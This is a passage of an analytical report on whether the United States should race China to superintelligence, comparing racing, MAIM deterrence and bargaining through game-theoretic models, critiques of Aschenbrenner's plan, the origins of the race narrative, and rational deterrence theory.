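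Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China bought chips for a national cloud-computing service and American analysts mistook this for a superintelligence project, the United States might attack for nothing. If the analysts missed a real project, the United States might act too late. Arnold worries most that, because both governments know this, each may fear that the other is about to strike on bad information and decide to strike first. This could happen even if neither is irrational or even hostile.

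The United States and China would also need some idea of what counts as going too far. Hendrycks and colleagues single out fully autonomous AI research, but Delaney notes that a country could approach this in small steps, none dramatic enough to justify an attack. In Amodei's account of 2026, AI increasingly helps to build its successors, which suggests that these steps have begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja give three answers. First, they say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Second, they argue that vague limits can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke it, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Third, they argue that poor intelligence about rivals would make any race to superintelligence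 dangerous, with or without MAIM.

The last answer is largely right. Poor visibility tempts states to attack early whether or not anyone has written a theory recommending it, and MAIM at least includes inspections. But the power grid example is weak support for vague limits, because everyone can recognise a national blackout, while it isn't obvious that anyone would recognise the day AI research became fully autonomous.

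Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise two further problems for deterrence. If AI makes computer systems much harder to hack, missiles may be the only credible threat left. And as algorithms improve, developers will need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, so there may eventually be no large data centre to attack. They still don't reject deterrence, since a few years' delay could be valuable if it gave people time to make AI safer.

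Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives that still aim to prevent war, but without threatening sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, reasoning that a country confident it can withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

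### A rival that responds to American moves

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and use it against them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states are well informed and care above all about survival. On that assumption an American project looks to China like a mortal threat. They see three ways in which the United States could race without inviting an attack, and think each defeats the purpose:

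- China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States might keep its project secret. But the project would need huge data centres, large amounts of power and many researchers, and the Soviet Union managed to spy even on the original Manhattan Project.
- China might expect to win the race itself and so see no need to attack. But then the race is close, and the lead that was supposed to pay for safety does not exist.

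Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about control. A country just a few months ahead could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast around that point, and such fast improvement would also make AI hardest to control. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, so winning the race might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

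Katzke and Futerman admit that a government could understand the risks of racing and still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build superintelligence. But the 20 percent figure depends partly on what China expects the United States to do. If an agreement brought it below 10 percent, the same government would hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore compare the situation to a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and think that even imperfect checks on compliance could be enough to make an agreement work.

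The case for deterrence and bargaining is weakest in its assumption about motives. Katzke and Futerman say that the argument for racing itself assumes that states care mainly about survival. Advocates of racing do see the United States this way, but not China. Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese government that might use superintelligence to dominate others even if nobody threatened it, and such a government might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. It might still accept restraint if it expected to lose the race or lose control of its AI, so bargaining could work even if China is expansionist. But Chinese leaders would then have to fear the technology more than they want the dominance it could bring.

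Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make fewer assumptions about Chinese motives. They deny that any opponent is certain to race whatever the United States does, and they take no position on whether the United States should race against such an opponent if one existed. They think American racing makes Chinese racing more likely because it gives Beijing reason to fear American domination and to believe that mutual restraint is hopeless. The prediction that China will race could then come true because Americans acted on it.

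They also argue that racing makes safety research harder. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Evaluations that reveal a danger are also of little use if the developer feels unable to stop.

In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race had started, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between the United States and China, and companies were giving away many of their best models. Fifteen months later Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. That judgement depends on evidence about China that this report examines later. Rendall and colleagues noted that the United States was not racing consistently either, since it had repeatedly loosened controls on selling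 advanced chips to China.

Rendall and colleagues also examine Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety work. The plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use the lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. A government with a lead could slow down, but the fear of its rival that made it race also gives it a reason not to.

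Instead, they recommend that the United States share what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the idea could work even between enemies. The comparison is imperfect because a lock did not make a Soviet warhead more powerful, whereas a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably would also make a rival's AI more useful.

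More demanding cooperation would need penalties for cheating as well as ways to detect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but concede there are few concrete proposals.

### Who promoted the story of a race

If Americans' belief in a Chinese race could help cause one, the origin of that belief matters. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that Chinese companies compete hard with American ones or that they smuggle chips.

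Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives much of the evidence, drawing on a study its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The most damaging item is a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

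Other companies used the story to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data.

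Some of those who warned about China also sold to the military. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In January 2025 its chief executive, Wang, ran a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that grew to more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chip and data-centre companies that would profit from the build-up he had called for.

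Advocates of racing can answer that a claim may be true even if the person making it profits from it. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Aschenbrenner may have invested as he did because he believed what he wrote. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and neither this plan nor the size of the American lead depends on anything Altman said.

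Companies with commercial interests in AI also disagree about how America can win the race. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic says it wins by keeping the best chips from China. Within months of his advertisement, Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against an American bid for monopoly. Anyone who dismissed the case for racing because of who paid for it would also have to be suspicious of the paper's case for MAIM.

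The evidence about motives is therefore a good reason not to take these people's word for what China is doing, but it is no reason to doubt claims that others can check, such as test results or court records.

The race narrative may also have affected China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, and the speaker had a reason to blame Washington, but it describes the mechanism that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

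### Where the three positions part

Those who would race, those who would deter and those who would bargain give different answers to seven questions.

1. Would China stop competing if it felt secure? Racers will not count on it. Supporters of MAIM think threats could hold China back either way. Katzke and Futerman need the answer to be yes, unless Chinese leaders are sufficiently afraid of the technology.
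2. How far does China's effort depend on America's? The case for racing treats Chinese determination as mostly fixed, while its critics think American racing could create it.
3. Do Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence would be decisive? If they do, an American project could provoke an attack. If they don't, MAIM has little force, but there is also less of a race to win.
4. Could each government see the other's progress clearly enough, and soon enough, to act on it?
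5. Would a threat of sabotage lead a government to stop its project, or to hide it and perhaps strike first?
6. Would China keep an agreement that it had some chance of breaking in secret, and how good would the checks have to be?
7. How does the danger of Chinese domination compare with the danger of losing control of AI, both in likelihood and in how bad it would be?

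## Does the argument for racing need an irrational rival?

Several of those seven questions concern China's character. How much the answers matter depends on what each side stands to gain by racing. In some races a government should race only if it strongly distrusts its rival, while in others it should race regardless of who the rival is.

### A worked example

Suppose two governments must each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named work.) This is a stag hunt, because both governments like mutual restraint best but neither wants to be the only one holding back.

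One side is unsure what kind of rival it faces. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will race regardless, and assume it will otherwise hold back. The table gives the average result of each choice in this game and in two variations.

| Game | Holding back | Racing | Holding back is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 4 − 4*p* | 3 − *p* | *p* is below one third |
| Early detection raises the 0 to 1.5 | 4 − 2.5*p* | 3 − *p* | *p* is below two thirds |
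| Racing alone pays 5 | 4 − 4*p* | 5 − 3*p* | never |

With the original payoffs, someone who sees a one in five chance that China will race regardless should favour holding back, and someone who otherwise agrees but puts the chance at one in two should favour racing. In the second game, a government that holds back finds out early if its rival is racing and can partly catch up, so both people should favour holding back even if their estimates stay the same.

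The third game is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing scores higher whatever China's character. Early detection doesn't change this, because racing still comes out at least half a point ahead. Restraint could become worthwhile only if something, such as a penalty, lowered the payoff for racing alone from 5 to below 4, the payoff for mutual restraint.

A government in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. An American who appeals to this game is therefore implying that the United States would break a pause that China was keeping. Many advocates of racing say instead that the United States would gladly slow down if it could trust China. That describes a stag hunt, where they have to show that *p* is above the threshold.

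An irrational rival might race regardless, but so might an expansionist one or one that did not understand the danger. Irrationality could also lead a government to hold back when racing would serve it better.

Fear can produce a race even between two governments that would prefer to hold back. Suppose the United States sees only a one in ten chance that China is set on racing, but believes China sees a one in two chance that the United States is. The United States should then expect China to race out of caution, and should race too. An estimate of *p* therefore has to account for what the rival thinks of us, which our conduct can change.

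The threshold also depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman's version of the stag hunt uses illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. (Their printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but their explanation requires this order.) With these payoffs, restraint is better unless the probability that the rival races is above eight in nine.

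### The fear of losing

In 2026, the writer Hunter Ash made a case for racing that requires no claim about the rival's character. He argued that building AGI amounts to using it, whereas a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival built AGI in secret and kept control of it. Ash concluded that restraint would make sense only if the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%".

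*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Ash and works out when he would be right. When its rival holds back, a government that builds superintelligence gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is *q*, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average, and not building is worth zero. Holding back is better when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

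This formula applies when the rival is holding back, so it does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Even a strong fear of a Chinese victory therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The worse it would be to lose to the rival, the more a country needs to trust the rival to hold back before doing so itself. Suppose winning has a value of 1, disaster has a value of -20, the chance of losing control is 10 percent, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing to the rival has a value of -1, holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below 55 percent. If losing has a value of -9, the threshold falls to about 20 percent. Someone who dreads Chinese domination can reasonably ask for much better evidence of Chinese restraint, but on these numbers they would have no reason to race if they knew China was holding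 back.

### Rational players who take risks

Formal work on AI races largely begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published as a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

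A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or the other's. If enmity is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and disaster happens half the time. If enmity is 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

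Every team in the model is rational. Enmity measures only how much a team minds losing, so two harmless teams that hated each other would still take large risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. If the two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners on safety. This complicates proposals to make AI development more transparent, since inspectors who confirmed that China was keeping an agreement might also reveal that it was only weeks behind.

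*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simplified model in which two countries each either develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first drops from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for shared risks such as war or losing control of the AI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

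Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone comes first 75 percent of the time. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent. Because first place is worth 80 more than second, that increase is worth 20. If the shared harm from acceleration is below 20, both countries accelerate. If it is above 20, mutual caution is also stable, as in a stag hunt.

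Even in the stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, however great the danger. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country exposes everyone to the full danger, so a second makes it no worse. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong.

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose one pace and keep it over repeated rounds, and AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, they earn something from ordinary AI, and careful development may earn more than hasty development. Suppose accelerating gives a net advantage of 10 points when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, caution is stable as long as it earns about 1.1 points more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 percent, caution has to earn 10 points more. Countries could therefore cooperate while AGI seems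 remote and stop cooperating as it gets closer, even if neither has become more hostile.

Using another RAND model, Root (2026) also found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks from misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rational governments can still choose to race however terrible the danger is. In Tan's model, two governments are already racing. Whichever deploys AGI first takes the whole prize if the AI works, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it doesn't.

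Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment uses up 10, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each government loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −200, because the risk of catastrophe is the same and there is no prize. Each government therefore hurries to deploy, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, the two values become −1,930 and −2,000. Deploying first is still better by 70, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whoever deploys.

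Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason the country has not to start one.

The rival's character matters again if one government thinks the other is less careful. Suppose it believes the rival's AI would work only 70 percent of the time. Letting the rival go first is then worth −300, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. Tan calls the additional 100 a "saviour premium". It formalizes Amodei's fear that Chinese projects will run risks that American companies avoid.

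If the American government thinks China would be less careful with advanced AI, then the worse the possible catastrophe, the more it will hurry. This is true even if China is neither irrational nor hostile. But a Chinese government with a low opinion of American safety would feel the same pressure. Each side would then hurry to prevent a catastrophe it expected the other to cause, even though they cannot both be right about who is more careful.

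### A catastrophe that makes governments stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The governments it describes also pursue only their own interests, but they pause if the danger is severe enough. A government that races and wins faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while one that pauses develops more slowly but faces no such risk if it wins.

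By their formulas, two equally capable governments can sustain a mutual pause when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. This assumes that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. If the ratio is below 1.6, both race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between those figures the game is a stag hunt, the only case in which a government's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

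When one side has a clear lead, the two governments may want different things. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The leader should pause whatever its rival does. The laggard should race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If an American government paused while ahead and watched China speed up, it would probably think China was treacherous or irrational, but racing would be rational for a country that was behind.

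Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan because they make different assumptions about how one government's restraint affects the danger. In Tan's model, a government that waits lets its rival deploy, and the odds of catastrophe stay the same. Neither government can choose an outcome in which nobody deploys, a possibility that the British railway memorandum of 1903 also left out. Tan defends this assumption, which sets *p* at 1 in the worked example, by arguing that once a race is under way, a rival accelerates by default.

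In the other model, pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe. If both governments pause, there is no catastrophe. If one of two equal governments pauses alone, it still wins 18 percent of the time, and wins safely, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 12 percent. Because the risk differs between racing and pausing, it does not cancel out when a government compares the two.

Tan's assumption is more plausible near the end of a race, when the rival has a system ready to deploy. Earlier, waiting could allow more time for safety research. In Tan's equations, AI becomes safer as research continues, but the comparison between going first and going second leaves out any time a government would add by waiting.

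Roussel and colleagues err in the other direction by assuming that a mutual pause removes all danger and still ends with somebody winning safely. A real moratorium might last for decades without anyone learning how to control superintelligence. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but a stable pause requires Chinese leaders to share that fear, and much of their evidence is American polling and statements by Western experts.

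### Is Aschenbrenner's plan consistent?

Rational players can end up racing in all of these models, so advocates of racing do not need to assume that China is irrational. Aschenbrenner's plan in *Situational Awareness* depends on China calculating well, though it also assumes that nobody can usefully bargain with China for now. Whether these assumptions are consistent depends on the stage of the plan.

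Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty early on, when the race is close, because either side could gain so much by breaking out of it. A perfectly rational China or United States would behave as he predicts.

Once the United States pulls ahead, the plan depends on China not attacking. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because rivals would have only a short time to disable the leader's data centres before the leader was permanently out of reach. In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, he wants the government to protect the data centres from sabotage and outright attack.

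Unless that protection is perfect, the plan also requires Chinese leaders to accept losing the race rather than risk a war. Suppose they value defeat at −80, a failed attack at −100, and a successful attack that restores the balance at 0. They would attack if they thought the chance of success was above 20 percent. If they expected a tolerable settlement worth −20 instead of defeat, they would attack only if they thought the chance was above 80 percent.

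Aschenbrenner would offer China a settlement once an American victory was clear, including a promise of noninterference, partly to avoid last-ditch attacks. His plan depends most on China acting rationally at this stage.

By then, an attack may no longer be possible. The settlement can prevent one only if Chinese leaders count on it while they still have a chance of stopping the Americans. They would have good reason to doubt it, because nothing would force the United States to keep its promise after it had won, and by Aschenbrenner's own account it would be tempted to use its power. Aschenbrenner thinks neither country could rely on a treaty while the other had much to gain by breaking it, yet he needs China to rely on a promise that the United States could break with few consequences.

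He could reply that a defeated China would not need to trust the United States, because refusing the offer would be worse. This is true only once the Americans are out of reach. A promise made after the race is over cannot slow it down, and Tan's model suggests making the offer earlier. With the numbers used above, guaranteeing the loser about 49 percent of the prize would keep either side from deploying until deployment was worthwhile for the two sides combined.

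In the last stage, the United States enforces the limits on China and everyone else. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation system, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and rested on American military power. The United States could impose such a system without trusting China, provided it could detect and punish violations.

The plan is coherent if China is an expansionist state that respects only strength. Such a state would break an early treaty if doing so might win the race. It would leave American data centres alone if an attack would probably fail, and it would accept a settlement once it had no better choice. Its goals would stay the same while its prospects changed. But it would also have to accept subordination rather than fight a war it would probably lose, whereas Japan's leaders chose to fight in 1941.

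The plan is harder to combine with the claim that China is reckless. If Chinese leaders would risk losing control of their AI because they fear defeat, that fear would also make them more willing to gamble on an attack. If they would take the risk only because they underestimate it, they might still be cautious about war, and the plan could work. But then good evidence of the danger might make them more careful with AI, at much less cost than a race.

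## How rational must an opponent be to be deterred?

Aschenbrenner's plan, MAIM and a treaty with penalties for cheating all rely at some point on threats to restrain Chinese leaders. Threats work only on rational opponents, which is a common objection to relying on them, but little rationality is required. An opponent has to notice the threat, dislike the threatened outcome, and let that dislike affect its choice. Threats can still fail against opponents who do all of this.

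### The basic condition

Suppose a government is considering a challenge, such as seizing an island or secretly breaking an agreement. It gains *G* if it goes unpunished, loses *L* if it is punished, and gets zero if it does nothing. If the government believes the chance of punishment is *p*, the challenge has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. The government holds back when this value is zero or less, which happens when *p* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*).

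If the government would gain 10 by going unpunished and lose 100 if punished (the numbers are invented), it holds back when it sees at least a 9 percent chance of punishment. If the gain is 50, the threshold is about 33 percent. Unlikely punishments can deter if they are bad enough. With a loss of 1,000, a 1 percent chance would be enough to deter the government from pursuing a gain of 10. This is how a nuclear threat can work even when carrying it out would be close to suicide.

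Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, state the same condition in words, that an attacker holds back if it expects less from attacking than from the status quo. As with Roosevelt's warning to the Cubans, deterrence depends on the opponent's own estimates.

If a government also expects to lose *S* by holding back, the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises to (*G* + *S*)/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and an *S* of 40, that chance is about 45 percent, compared with 9 percent when *S* is zero. When *S* is larger than *L*, even certain punishment will not deter the government. Fidel Castro may have been near this point in October 1962, when he urged Nikita Khrushchev to answer an American invasion of Cuba with a nuclear strike, because an invasion would probably have ended his government anyway. Beijing's *S* would also be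 high if it believed that an American lead in AI would be fatal to it.

### Ambition, error and insensitivity to loss

A threat can fail because the opponent has large ambitions, misjudges the threat, or would act the same regardless of what it might lose. The table shows how some changes to the first example alter the chance of punishment needed to deter the opponent.

| Change to the example | Gain | Loss, as it affects the choice | Cost of doing nothing | Chance of punishment needed |
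|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| Larger ambition | 50 | 100 | 0 | 33% |
| Costly status quo | 10 | 100 | 40 | 45% |
| Loss counts for a tenth | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Loss counts for nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A government with large ambitions is harder to deter, but a heavier punishment can still deter it. If the defender can raise the loss from 100 to 500, a government that stands to gain 50 is again deterred by a 9 percent chance of punishment. Much of what the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror called craziness in *Crazy States* (1971) was ambition of this kind. His criteria included how extreme a state's goals were, how strongly it was committed to them, how much risk it would accept and how well it fitted means to ends. A state could have crazy goals and still pursue them competently, which would make it more dangerous than an incompetent one.

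Mistaken beliefs don't change the required chance of punishment. A government in the first row that puts the chance at 5 percent will go ahead even if the defender is certain to respond, and that choice is rational given its beliefs. Leaders may be especially prone to such errors in a crisis. *Rationality at the Brink* (1978) describes how they want both to keep their prestige and to avoid war, although these aims conflict. When the evidence is ambiguous, a leader may suppress the conflict between them, for instance by deciding that standing firm will also keep the peace.

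Insensitivity to loss is the only one of these failures that is irrational in the strict sense. It means a leader would regret the punishment but doesn't let the prospect of it affect the decision, as when someone orders an attack in a rage. Pol Pot's indifference to the fate of Cambodia's cities was different, because a threat to something he did value might still have deterred him.

In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus (2019) makes a similar distinction among leaders whom opponents consider mad. Opponents may think a leader calculates rationally from extreme preferences, such as the view that a war killing hundreds of thousands would be a minor loss. Or they may think the leader sometimes doesn't weigh consequences at all.

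Each failure needs a different remedy. Clearer warnings may be enough to deter a government that has misjudged the threat, but they will do little to deter one that understood the threat and wanted the prize anyway.

### The dispute over deterrence theory

By the 1980s, several political scientists had concluded from case studies that deterrence theory poorly described how leaders decide. Two of them, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, argued that leaders often issue challenges because they are weak at home or desperate abroad, and then persuade themselves that the opponent will give way. Stein studied Egypt, whose president, Anwar Sadat, went to war in 1973 because he could not accept Israel's continued hold on the Sinai, even though he knew that Israel was militarily stronger.

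In a 1989 exchange on the subject in *World Politics*, Achen and Snidal called the procedures behind the case-study tests "so biased as to be useless". Researchers who study crises mostly see cases in which somebody has already issued a challenge, and miss those in which a threat prevented a crisis. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to attack a neighbour, threats stop 90 of them before a crisis begins, and six of the other ten go to war. A study of the crises would find that deterrence failed to prevent war in six cases out of ten, when it had failed in only six out of 100.

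Researchers also classify the same crisis differently. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan. Achen and Snidal point out that one study counted this as a success for deterrence, another counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not consider the crisis acute enough.

Fearon (2002) adds that states choose which disputes to enter. A challenger that expected no resistance may retreat when the defender makes a serious threat. One that expected resistance and went ahead anyway learns little from the threat, even if it is sincere. Threats made after a challenge will therefore tend to fail in the crises where they are most credible. Such failures are poor evidence that the challengers were irrational, or that threats made before a challenge don't work.

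Lebow and Stein replied that rational deterrence theory depends on assumptions about leaders that are often false. It assumes that leaders are instrumentally rational, take risks for gain, are unconstrained by domestic politics, and know whether they are attacking or defending. The last assumption is doubtful in a race, where both governments may think they are defending themselves. Lebow and Stein also doubted many of deterrence's supposed successes, because a state that didn't attack may never have intended to.

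Achen and Snidal had argued that in statistical studies this problem makes deterrence look weaker than it is. If half the pairs of countries in a sample never had hostile intentions, a measured 10 percent reduction in the risk of war would mean a 20 percent reduction among the rest. But that correction requires knowing how many pairs were hostile, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

Part of the dispute was about what "rational" means. Achen and Snidal disagreed about whether leaders calculate expected values, but both thought the theory could hold if leaders behaved as though they did. In 1990 Frank Zagare, another deterrence theorist, distinguished instrumental rationality from procedural rationality, which requires a leader to gather and weigh evidence well. Evidence that leaders misread their opponents counts against procedural rationality but is compatible with instrumental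 rationality.

Zagare objects that classical deterrence theory has to assume governments are rational when threats restrain them and irrational when they make threats. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* explains the problem with the game of Chicken, a common model of a nuclear standoff. Each side would most like to attack while the other gives way, and least like a conflict that destroys both. Since each would rather give way than be destroyed, neither has a rational reason to carry out the threat that is supposed to keep the peace.

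The difficulty disappears if a government would rather carry out its threat than give way. Under MAIM, a government might well prefer quietly corrupting a rival's training run to doing nothing, but a preference for firing missiles at a nuclear power is harder to believe.

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, thinks that most leaders are rational, but that this isn't enough to ensure that they can be deterred. In *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001), he argued that American planners had assumed opponents who were also well informed and reasonable by American standards. In his main case, a possible war over Taiwan, he argued that Chinese leaders might see losing the island as a threat to their hold on power, and so might take risks that Americans would think absurd. In the terms used above, their *S* would be high. Payne wanted planners to study what each opponent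 believes and values, and wanted defences in case deterrence failed.

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in *How States Think* (2023) that states are rational most of the time. They call a decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from real deliberation. By this test, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were both rational. Critics think the test is too easy to pass, since a government could deliberate carefully about a credible theory while ignoring evidence that the theory doesn't fit the case. But even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right, their examples give little reason to expect that China can be deterred, since American threats did not stop Japan.

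### The advantages of seeming mad

Leaders sometimes have a reason to appear less rational than they are. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) argues that some attributes of rationality are disadvantages in certain conflicts. If two drivers are heading towards each other and one seems not to care about dying, the other will probably swerve.

Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist, had made a similar argument in a 1959 lecture that McManus describes. He imagined a blackmailer whom others think "at least 1% likely to do anything". By the formula above, a 1 percent chance of war is enough to make the victim give in if war would be about 100 times as bad for the victim as the concession. Ellsberg also saw that an entirely predictable blackmailer could succeed if he was known to be indifferent to the harm war would do. He later told McManus that he had meant the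 lecture as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice.

Richard Nixon called the idea the "Madman Theory". He told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. Donald Trump used a version of it in trade talks. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* recounts that in 2017 he told his negotiator to warn South Korea that "this crazy guy will pull out of the deal".

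Leaders who feign madness have difficulty persuading anyone that they are truly mad, as an article in Lawfare points out. But calculating leaders still try it, so strange behaviour is weaker evidence of irrationality. In August 2026, for example, the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* suggested that Trump might be deliberately alternating between claims of peace and attacks on Iran.

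A reputation for madness can also make a threat less effective. For a threat to work, the opponent has to believe they will be left alone if they give in. McManus argues that whether the opponent believes this depends on how far the supposed madness extends. If a leader seems extreme about one issue, an opponent can concede on that issue and hope for peace, but if he seems extreme about everything, the opponent may prefer to fight early because each concession would strengthen him for the next demand.

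In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on Hitler, who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials conceded the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, partly because they believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler's extreme preferences were limited to uniting Germans. The concession would have made sense if they were right.

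Others have the least incentive to comply when a leader may attack regardless of what they do. Suppose the chance of attack is 30 percent if they resist and 28 percent if they comply. Complying then reduces the risk by only two percentage points, too little to justify meeting most demands.

This also applies to claims about China. If Chinese leaders hold extreme preferences only about Taiwan, an AI agreement that leaves Taiwan alone might still be possible. The claim that China's demands have no limit requires evidence from several unrelated issues.

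### Tests on leaders thought to be mad

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2020) tested the theory statistically. She measured leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and compared them with records of military disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A coding error affected the original results, so the figures here use her corrected estimates.

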